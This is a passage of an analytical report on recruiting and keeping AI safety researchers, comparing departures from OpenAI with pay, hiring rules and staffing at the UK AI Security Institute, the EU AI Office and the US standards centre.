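The press will report that a famous researcher resigned in protest, but usually not that a colleague left to care for a parent. In the invented example below, Company B appears to have ten times as many unhappy researchers, but people leave Company A at three times the rate.

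| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the start of the year | 50 | 200 |
| Leave during the year | 15 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Announce it publicly | 1 | 10 |

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Since May 2024, former OpenAI employees have been able to criticise the company without risking their vested shares. Public interest in AI risk has also grown greatly. So protest resignations would probably have become more visible even if safety researchers were leaving at the same rate as before.

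Press lists also mix people in different roles. Mint, for example, lists Heidecke and Achiam alongside OpenAI's former chief revenue officer and chief marketing officer. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests that Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, but most of that time was at OpenAI.

The best estimate of the share of safety researchers who left OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and about 16 remained. Nearly half had therefore left in less than a year, compared with roughly 18 per cent a year for the whole company on SignalFire's figures. Kokotajlo had resigned in protest and was estimating from outside, and people may disagree about who belonged in the group. But Fortune and Transformer together name 16 people who left, which is close to the 14 or so his estimate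 implies. Safety researchers almost certainly left OpenAI unusually fast in 2024. There is no comparable estimate for 2026, or for Anthropic in any year.

Transformer tracked the ten people, apart from administrative and communications staff, whom OpenAI had credited on a Superalignment grants announcement in December 2023. Only three were still at the company the following May, and one of those, Collin Burns, had gone by August. Starting from a list made before anyone left avoids the bias towards famous departures, but ten people are too few to support a general departure rate, and some were not researchers. Someone could do the same with everyone credited on each lab's safety papers and model reports, checking every name a year or two later.

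### Where the leavers went

Several of the best-known people who left OpenAI continued to work on safety. Leike went to Anthropic, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, and Brundage founded one that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it will build advanced AI safely, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of its research is safety work. Schulman joined Anthropic to focus on alignment but left about six months later for another AI start-up, so whether a survey counted him as a safety researcher might depend on when it was taken.

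These moves hurt the field much less than one would expect from the resignations, because the people who can supervise junior researchers still work in it. The field did lose Sharma if he followed his plan to study poetry. Coxon's departure did not reduce the number of people working on safety, and could increase it if he decides to do that work.

The distribution of researchers still matters. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its strongest critics. If safety researchers move from the labs they trust least to the ones they trust most, the field stays the same size, but the least careful lab has fewer people who will object to a dangerous release. Those who move can do more at an employer that listens to them, and may help it set an example for other labs. But that example helps little in an emergency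 at the lab they left, because they no longer have access to its models or a say in whether it stops.

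## The UK AI Security Institute: paying specialists above the civil service scale

Researchers who leave a lab usually lose access to its unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body with offices near Parliament, is one of the few other employers that can give them such access. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tries to recruit the same people as the labs and METR, but must hire them as civil servants.

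### Grades, competition and vetting

A civil service job normally belongs to a grade, and the grade sets the salary, so a manager can't simply offer an exceptional engineer twice the usual amount. The law also requires departments to fill posts through fair and open competition, and some successful candidates need security vetting before they can start.

The specialists the institute wanted were used to being hired much faster. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, puts the normal time from application to first day in their field at one week in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). That sounds very fast for a job with several technical interviews, and the Commission gives no data to support it. Even if hiring usually takes longer, a candidate with three other offers may not wait a month.

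Open competitions for top posts also tend to select insiders. Markson (2025), in *Civil service appointments down by 38%*, reports that 74 per cent of those appointed through the most senior externally advertised competitions in 2024–25 were already civil servants. Very few of them are likely to have spent years training neural networks, though they may well have been the best candidates for those jobs.

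### Hiring by exception

The Commission can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, argued that an exemption was justified because the team had to start work quickly and needed skills the rest of government did not have.

Departments can make exceptional appointments below director level themselves, for up to two years, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. They need the Civil Service Commission's approval in advance to appoint directors and above, or anyone else who earns at least a director's minimum salary. An engineer can therefore need approval because of her pay, even if she manages nobody.

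The Commission tried out "class approvals" with the institute so that the institute would not have to make a separate request for each recruit. In a class approval, the Commission agrees to several exceptional appointments under set conditions before the department knows who the recruits will be. The institute can then make an offer as soon as it has chosen someone. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) distinguishes this from a bulk approval, which covers people the department has already named.

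The conditions cover the type of role and the selection method, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reports on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitors this use. The approvals initially covered only a small number of people. The Commission raised the limit once it trusted the institute's processes, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

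The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of people appointed by exception at director level or above. Its *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes a director of data at the water regulator Ofwat, appointed for 24 months. Most of the institute's researchers are probably too junior to appear on these lists. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request, DSIT said it had made three appointments by exception in August 2024, all below the senior civil service, and that many of its recent exceptions were short-term technical hires for the institute.

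Technical applicants now send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's careers page. Applicants for the institute's other jobs don't have to answer in the rigid format that civil service interviews are known for. The institute has not published how long the process takes, so outsiders can't tell how close it has come to one week.

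### The pay scale

The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". Employees can spend the allowance like any other pay, but calling it an allowance lets the institute keep the base salary on the civil service scale. The table uses the levels in the institute's July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. The institute's *Expression of Interest* page for researchers on AI agents listed the same levels in August.

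| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The institute says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. It has put these jobs outside the government's special pay framework for digital and data staff, which suggests that even the pay under that framework would have been too low.

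The employer pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base salary, excluding the allowance. At level 7 that comes to about £21,600, or 15 per cent of total salary. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000. The main civil service scheme pays a retirement income linked to salary, so a smaller base also means a smaller pension. A foreign researcher who plans to stay for two years may not value even the £21,600 highly.

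The AI Security Institute has raised base pay at every level but cut the allowance by the same amount, so each level's total salary has stayed the same. An older advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* offered level 7 recruits a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance, plus a pension contribution of about £19,900. The base has since risen by 8.5 per cent, and the allowance has fallen to keep the total at £145,000. Existing staff may have received raises by moving up a level, but a new recruit at level 7 gets only about £1,700 a year more than before, all of it in pension contributions.

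### What the same person could earn elsewhere

The closest public comparison in London is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In August 2026 it advertised a job building AI agents to protect old industrial control systems from hackers. Like many of the AI Security Institute's jobs, the job combined AI with security, and candidates had to be eligible for security clearance.

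| Post | Yearly salary |
|---|---|
| Turing Institute, AI for cyber defence | £45,505–51,241 |
| Turing Institute, senior research associate | £57,000–58,482 |
| AI Security Institute, levels 3 to 7 | £65,000–145,000 |
| Ministry of Defence, chief AI officer | Up to £185,000 |
| METR, technical staff | About £215,000–377,000 |

The AI Security Institute's lowest salary is 27 per cent above the top of the range for the Turing cyber post, which lasted only 12 months. A British academic could get a large raise by joining the institute.

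The base salaries give a rough idea of what ordinary civil servants at the same grades earn, and total pay at the institute is up to about twice that. Based on DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, the average permanent employee of the department and its agencies cost about £84,000, including employer pension contributions and National Insurance. A level 7 researcher at the institute costs £166,600 before National Insurance.

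City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* describes a Ministry of Defence job running AI across the armed forces. The salary shows that the government will sometimes pay a technical leader more than £145,000. The institute could probably afford to do the same. A hundred people at level 7 would cost £16.7 million a year in salary and pension contributions, a quarter of the £66 million annual budget given on the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Raising all their salaries to £185,000 would add £4 million. The £145,000 ceiling therefore seems to reflect what the government is willing to pay a civil servant more than a shortage of money.

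METR's pay range, converted to pounds, begins almost 50 per cent above the institute's usual maximum. Typical lab researchers earn far more in total, but the best estimates come from the United States, and pay in the labs' London offices may be lower. Suppose a London lab offers a researcher £300,000 a year in salary and shares, and the institute offers her £145,000. By choosing the institute, she would give up £155,000 a year before tax, or about £82,000 after tax and National Insurance, assuming they take 47 per cent of the difference. To make up for that loss, she would have to value the institute's mission, conditions and better pension at about £82,000 a year.

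### Access, influence and responsibility

Some researchers do seem to value them that highly. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, left DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that he thought he could achieve much more there than on a lab's safety team, because few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured the institute.

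Irving had also felt uneasy at the labs, because safety research there can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He called it a personal relief to do work he was confident was good overall. In the reservation wage formula, moving to the institute removed a drawback of his previous job and added an attraction. His essay does not discuss pay, and the institute published it to attract applicants, so he was unlikely to dwell on what he had given up.

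The institute tests major models before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had held back because of its hacking abilities. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, says the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. Irving notes that some research is easier inside a company than at the institute, such as work that requires full access to a model's internal workings or very large training runs.

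Researchers can also influence policy quickly. In his first few days at the institute, Irving helped check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were to make at a summit in Seoul. A lab researcher would normally have to go through the company's policy staff to influence such wording.

Young recruits may get responsibility early. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours.

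The institute also takes people on secondment, where they work temporarily while keeping a job at another organisation. This suits someone who wants to try government work without giving up a university post. Under an agreement with Australia, staff may also be able to spend time at the Australian AI Safety Institute (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

### Who can't take the job

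The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and can sponsor their visas. For other jobs, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having the right to live in Britain permanently. An American could join the team that tests chatbots by attacking them, but usually could not work on policy based on its results.

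Security clearance also excludes some people. Everyone needs a criminal record check and basic screening. The institute strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some roles require further vetting.

| Check | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|
| Counter-terrorism check (CTC) | At least 2 years |
| Security check (SC) | At least 2 years, or 5 for the July 2026 security engineering post |
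| Developed vetting (DV) | At least 10 years |

The institute gives differing figures for the years of residence that SC clearance requires, so a candidate would have to ask about the particular job. It says it will sponsor successful applicants for clearance, but they still need the years of residence. It asks for higher clearance only where a role needs it, which helps, but a newly arrived foreigner still has fewer jobs to choose from. If she takes a two-year post that doesn't need clearance, she may become eligible for the others just as her appointment ends.

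In the older cyber security advertisement, the institute asked recruits to work at least four days a week, stay for at least 24 months and spend part of each week in Whitehall. For a recruit who stays two years, a £40,000 move to London costs £20,000 a year, as much as the difference between one pay level and the next.

People who already live in Britain can also work from government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford, if the role allows it. The advertisements give only one pay scale. If it applies at every office, £105,000 in a city where prices are 30 per cent lower buys as much as £150,000 in London.

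### How many people work there

The institute had 75 full-time equivalent staff in the September 2025 headcount. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, while the institute claimed more than 100 technical staff alone the following month. The newspaper may have been counting only technical staff, or the institute may have included part-time employees and secondees. The institute is much larger than METR on any of these figures.

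Staff have come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Besides Irving, the early recruits from labs included Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team and became the institute's chief technology officer. Few other government bodies could have hired either of them. But both were senior and had a chance to shape a new institution, so hiring them isn't evidence that the institute can attract mid-career lab engineers, who would give up as much pay for less influence.

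In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but a month later the institute's careers page listed no technical vacancies. It may have been between recruitment rounds, or still adjusting to a change of department. The new government decided to close DSIT in summer 2026, and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

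### Turnover and departures

No retention rate for the institute seems to be public. DSIT's annual report gives a turnover figure only for the whole department, and the National Audit Office, Parliament and freedom of information requests do not appear to have produced one for the institute.

In 2025–26, 12.8 per cent of DSIT's core staff left the department, including 6.3 per cent who left the civil service altogether. If the institute's technical staff left at the department's rate, it would lose about 13 out of 100 each year. That estimate is probably too low, because most civil servants have permanent jobs and can't double their pay by moving to another employer in London.

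Short appointments could produce much higher turnover even if all the staff were happy, because in a team of constant size, the share that leaves each year is one divided by the average stay in years.

| Average stay | Staff to replace each year, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 |
| 3 years | 33 |
| 5 years | 20 |
| 8 years | 13 |

If everyone left after two years, the institute would have to hire 50 technical people a year to stay at 100. Those 50 hires would equal about 7 per cent of the estimated technical safety workforce in autumn 2026.

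Several leaders left or changed roles in 2026.

| Person | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Left to found a nonprofit, and planned to continue as an adviser |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment team | Co-founded the same nonprofit |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Became part-time vice-chair |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Henry de Zoete was director by September |

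In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for returning to the Bay Area and called the institute his favourite job so far. He thought government had in many ways become less of an obstacle over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom. The Commission had given it more exceptions for much the same reason.

His nonprofit, Resolution, studies how to be confident in advance that a very powerful AI system will behave safely. More members of the institute's alignment team are joining it, along with researchers from Timaeus, another nonprofit. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, but some staff work remotely from London, so some of the institute's team could join without moving home. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

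Irving's family reasons explain his own move better than they explain why colleagues followed him. Resolution's founders wanted theorists and engineers from several research areas to work in one organisation. They decided against joining a lab partly because they might need to warn the public loudly if alignment proved too hard. The founders don't mention that a civil servant would also find it difficult to give such a warning. They also don't say what Resolution pays, so higher salaries may have helped.

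Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Beaumont's post was temporary from the start, and the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) addressed de Zoete as director in a letter dated 7 September. The careers page also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director, without giving a date or reason.

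None of these people is known to have left for a frontier lab. That is mildly encouraging for the institute, but a junior engineer's move to DeepMind for twice the salary would probably not be reported. The institute has lost much of its senior technical leadership within a year, though most of its known leavers still work on AI safety.

The government can place conditions on civil servants who leave for outside jobs, for up to two years if they are senior and one year otherwise. In 2025–26 DSIT received 33 applications under these rules and approved them all, 12 with conditions. The rules therefore seem to stop few people from taking a new job, although a condition such as not dealing with former colleagues could make an evaluator less useful to a lab.

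### Fair competition and equal pay

Open competition protects the civil service from ministers who want to give jobs to their allies, and it gives people without connections a chance. Exceptions weaken both benefits. They caused a public row in 2024, when critics questioned appointments that the new government made soon after the July election. Departments had made 6,977 exceptional appointments in 2023–24, about 7 per cent of all appointments.

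The Civil Service Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had approved themselves in July and August 2024. In its annual report, it said it was largely satisfied with how departments had used them. It also began publishing its list of senior exceptions every month. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, says the Commission helped the AI Security Institute by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility, "not by lowering standards".

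The technical assessments support her claim, because a minister's friend who can't write code would struggle to pass a coding test and several technical interviews. Even 100 exceptional appointments a year at the institute would be under 1.5 per cent of the 2023–24 total.

But technical tests help people without connections less. AI safety employers already rely heavily on referrals, and an institute that hired only people its staff knew could still put them all through demanding interviews. Public advertising reduces this risk, and the institute advertises many of its jobs. The Commission could answer the objection better by publishing how many recruits applied through an advertisement and how many already knew someone at the institute. The Commission helped design the scheme, so its view that the pilot succeeded is not independent evidence.

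The objection about pay is harder to answer, because the institute could have a level 7 researcher on £145,000 working beside a policy official of the same grade on about half as much. The official may have equally rare skills, but fewer rich companies want to hire her. Paying everyone the same would be expensive. Even the smallest technical allowance, £25,150, would cost about £92 million a year if all 3,648 of DSIT's core staff received it, more than the institute's annual budget.

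The two-year limit on ordinary exceptions stops departments from using them to fill permanent posts, but it also makes good researchers harder to keep. When an appointment ends, the institute has to get approval for an extension, persuade the researcher to compete for a permanent post, or let her go. By then she has tested unreleased models and knows people at every major lab, so she can probably earn much more elsewhere than she could when she arrived.

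## The EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The British institute can test a model but can't stop a company from selling it. The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels can fine the company and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has no comparable powers and tests models mostly through voluntary agreements with their makers. The EU and US offices both want to hire people who could work at a frontier lab, but neither can pay them close to what a lab would.

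### How many people work at the AI Office

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In December 2023 the EU promised 80 extra staff to implement it, though the European Business Review noted that the office seemed to be spreading them across all its teams, including some with little to do with enforcement. When the Commission launched the office in 2024, commissioner Thierry Breton spoke of its "140 talented women and men", as quoted in BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*, but the office took about two years to reach that number.

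| Date | Whole office | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | Not reported |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not reported |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July–August 2026 | About 145 | 35–37 |

The 2025 figures come from Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the official June 2026 figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The latest total is from Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report that puts the number working on the most powerful models at about 35. Other press reports that summer put the safety unit at 36 or 37. Virkkunen's figure may be higher because she included people on temporary assignments,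 or because a few people have since left.

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. It was still 15 short the following summer.

About half of the EU AI Office works on enforcement. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in summer 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The other units promote AI in areas such as robotics and health care.

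The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives the impression that 38 new staff were about to start work when enforcement began in August. AP was probably describing the same posts, in which case the Commission had only just begun to advertise them.

### A one-year contract and a multiple-choice test

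*Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that the European Commission published that July, describes contracts in Brussels that last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff belong to function group IV, the highest for contract staff, and paralegals to group III. The Commission wants specialists in fields including model evaluation, interpretability and AI security, so the posts overlap closely with those at METR and the British institute.

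Applicants had until 8 September 2026 to register with the EU's central recruitment office and fill in a separate form. When a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best-matched applicants and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer, and the Commission can cancel or postpone the posts if the budget falls short. Someone who applied on the last day for a post that opens in June 2027 would wait nine months for the selection to begin.

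Applicants must also be EU citizens and know two EU languages. This excludes most of the American and British researchers who dominate the field, as well as Indian or Chinese researchers who have worked in Europe for years. According to Transformer, the Commission also faces informal pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. A manager who has found a good German candidate may therefore have to keep looking. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is an unspoken political wish and not a formal rule.

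Many Europeans who qualify live outside Brussels. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that they often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. A researcher who moves to Brussels for the AI Office may find few other safety employers there when her contract ends.

### What the pay is worth after tax

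The Commission did not state a salary in the July call. Transformer found salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 advertised in 2025 for various posts at the office. EU staff pay income tax on their salaries to the EU instead of Belgium, at rates rising from 8 to 45 per cent. Those who move to Belgium for the job usually receive an expatriation allowance, worth 16 per cent of the total of their basic salary and any family allowances.

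The table shows roughly what these terms are worth to a single person. It assumes that the advertised salaries exclude the allowance, that tax, pension and insurance contributions take a quarter of basic salary, and that she receives the allowance in full. The last column gives the salary a private company in Belgium would have to pay to leave her with the same amount, if deductions there took 45 per cent.

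| Advertised salary | Take-home pay without allowance | Take-home pay with allowance | Equivalent private salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | $41,000 | $50,000 | $91,000 |
| $90,000 | $68,000 | $82,000 | $149,000 |
| $120,000 | $90,000 | $109,000 | $199,000 |

On these assumptions, take-home pay in the best-paid posts is much closer to the British institute's than the advertised salaries suggest. A British researcher on £145,000 takes home nearly £89,000, or about $118,000, before pension contributions. But a one-year contract post may pay well below the top of the range, and the EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer an exceptional candidate more.

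Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but can't compete in AI. If a frontier lab pays a researcher $1 million and tax takes half, she still keeps more than four times as much as the best-paid specialist in the table.

### The search for a scientific adviser

The office's lead scientific adviser guides its work on testing general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Commission filled the post about a year and a half after applications closed.

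Early in its search for a lead scientific adviser on AI, the European Commission looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist. They also argued that a weak adviser would make it harder to recruit everyone else, since good researchers want to work under someone they respect. Britain and the United States had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers within months of setting up their AI safety institutes.

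The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had not chosen anyone by the following May. It told Euronews that it would prefer a European. EU institutions can hire other nationals under certain conditions. The Commission tried to do so in 2023, when it picked the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president.

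The job finally went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that automated systems behave as intended, as the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* had listed him in June 2026 among the Italians on a panel advising the Commission. He met the preference for a European and had experience from outside the EU institutions. By the time he was appointed, the rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and the office had overseen the drafting of its code of practice for AI companies without a scientific adviser.

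The safety unit waited almost as long for a permanent head. In *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that Delescluse had been appointed to the post, which had been vacant since the office was set up in June 2024. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on a Politico article.

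Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it lost good candidates for these two posts, rejected them or never had any. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that some applicants for jobs across the office had taken other work while they waited for an answer.

Long delays also change which candidates are left. Suppose 100 ordinary candidates each have a 10 per cent chance a month of accepting another job, and 100 outstanding ones each have a 20 per cent chance. After six months, 53 of the ordinary candidates are still available but only 26 of the outstanding ones. After 18 months, the numbers are 15 and 2. An employer that takes this long may wrongly conclude that outstanding people never apply, because most of those who applied have taken other jobs.

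### Whom the office has attracted

Despite all this, the office has hired people whom a lab or safety nonprofit would be glad to have. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute.

At least two people moved the other way in 2025, from the AI Office to the British institute. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by summer 2026. Other departures could go unnoticed because the Commission doesn't usually name junior officials. No retention rate for the office seems to be public.

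These hires suggest that some specialists value the work enough to accept the pay and the wait. The office offers a rare chance to enforce binding rules on frontier labs. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain thinks the office needs competitive pay, more secure contracts and direct communication channels to attract enough of these specialists.

### More powers than people to use them

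Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, require access to the models and order the companies to reduce serious risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Office has identified four main dangers: AI that helps people carry out biological or similar attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible for them had 36 people, or nine for each danger. If the unit monitored ten companies, it would have less than one person for each danger at each company, even if its staff did nothing else.

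| Estimate | Staff |
|---|---|
| The two enforcement units in summer 2026 | 71 |
| The same units if all 40 new posts are filled and nobody leaves | 111 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | 160 |
| Minimum for the two units proposed by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament | 200 |

The Pour Demain figure is from Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both minimums come from people who want strict enforcement, and neither is a precise measure of the workload. Lawfare also compares the office with the Commission team that enforces EU rules for large online platforms, which started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

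The office can get some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). But the panel's members have other jobs, and the office's staff have to turn their advice into a legal case that can survive a challenge from a company's lawyers.

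More staff wouldn't solve the problem of access to models. Before August, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, because they needed the company's consent. The new powers should make access easier.

The office therefore probably has enough people to pursue a few important cases, but not to examine every leading model closely. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the 2027 recruits will arrive after those months, which makes the shortage worse.

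### The US centre's staff, pay and hiring rules

The Biden administration founded the US centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. One of its first senior hires was its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

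The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre doesn't seem to publish its headcount. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contractors. People on loan from other agencies could raise that number.

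Ordinary federal salary scales stop a little below $200,000 a year, well under the bottom of METR's current range. Most federal jobs are open only to American citizens, and security clearances normally require citizenship. A foreign researcher who could join METR on an H-1B visa therefore usually could not do similar work for the government.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) blames the government's shortage of AI specialists on slow hiring and uncompetitive pay, as well as diversity programmes and the low prestige of federal jobs. The institute is close to the Trump administration. Its report covers the whole government, so its account may not fully fit the centre.

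Direct-hire authority lets a US agency skip most of the usual hiring procedures for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. An agency can also place jobs in the "excepted service", outside the normal competitive system, and the personnel office can sometimes approve higher pay for technical staff. The America First Policy Institute wants agencies to use these options more widely. It also proposes a reserve of technical staff who could help the government while keeping their private careers. That might work well for building software, but an engineer employed by one lab could hardly judge a rival's unreleased model.

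### A new name and threatened dismissals

In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs very soon. Federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two and are much easier to dismiss then. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so many of its specialists were probably on probation. According to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, sources told Axios that NIST was preparing to cut 497 posts, which they believed would gut the institute.

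The institute survived, and the 497 figure was a forecast for all of NIST, so we can't tell from it how many AI specialists were dismissed or left out of fear. But even people who kept their jobs had learned that the government might dismiss its newest staff however well they worked. Someone who has just left a lab for the government benefits little from the protections that, the America First Policy Institute complains, make federal employees too hard to fire.

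In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact within the government. The centre continued to test advanced models, so an evaluator could have much the same tasks as before. But someone who joined mainly to protect the public from AI companies might value the job less than someone who joined to set technical standards.

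### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, the government chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

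Brussels and London look for recruits with frontier lab experience. If that experience can also lead to someone losing a government job within four days, lab researchers have good reason to hesitate before taking one. They may have to give up unvested shares to leave, and they can't get these back if the new job falls through.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CyberScoop. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November.

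The staff were also losing control over their results. In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. By November it had stopped publishing its research. Researchers who had accepted a government salary to inform the public had lost much of their reason for taking the job, though those who mainly wanted to warn officials could still do that.

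In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

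The centre had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News mentions departures but gives no numbers, so the effect of these changes on ordinary staff is unknown. The turnover of directors is much better documented, and it affects everyone else because researchers often choose a job based on who will lead the work.

### Pricing the two risks

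A recruit in Brussels risks losing her contract, while one in Washington may keep her job but see its purpose change. The engineer from the first section illustrates both risks. She could earn 200,000 at home and values the new job's mission and conditions at 50,000 a year. Moving would cost her 60,000, and prices in the new city are 20 per cent higher.

In Brussels, her reservation wage depends on how long she can expect to stay. If the chance of renewal is r each year, up to a limit of six years, her expected stay is

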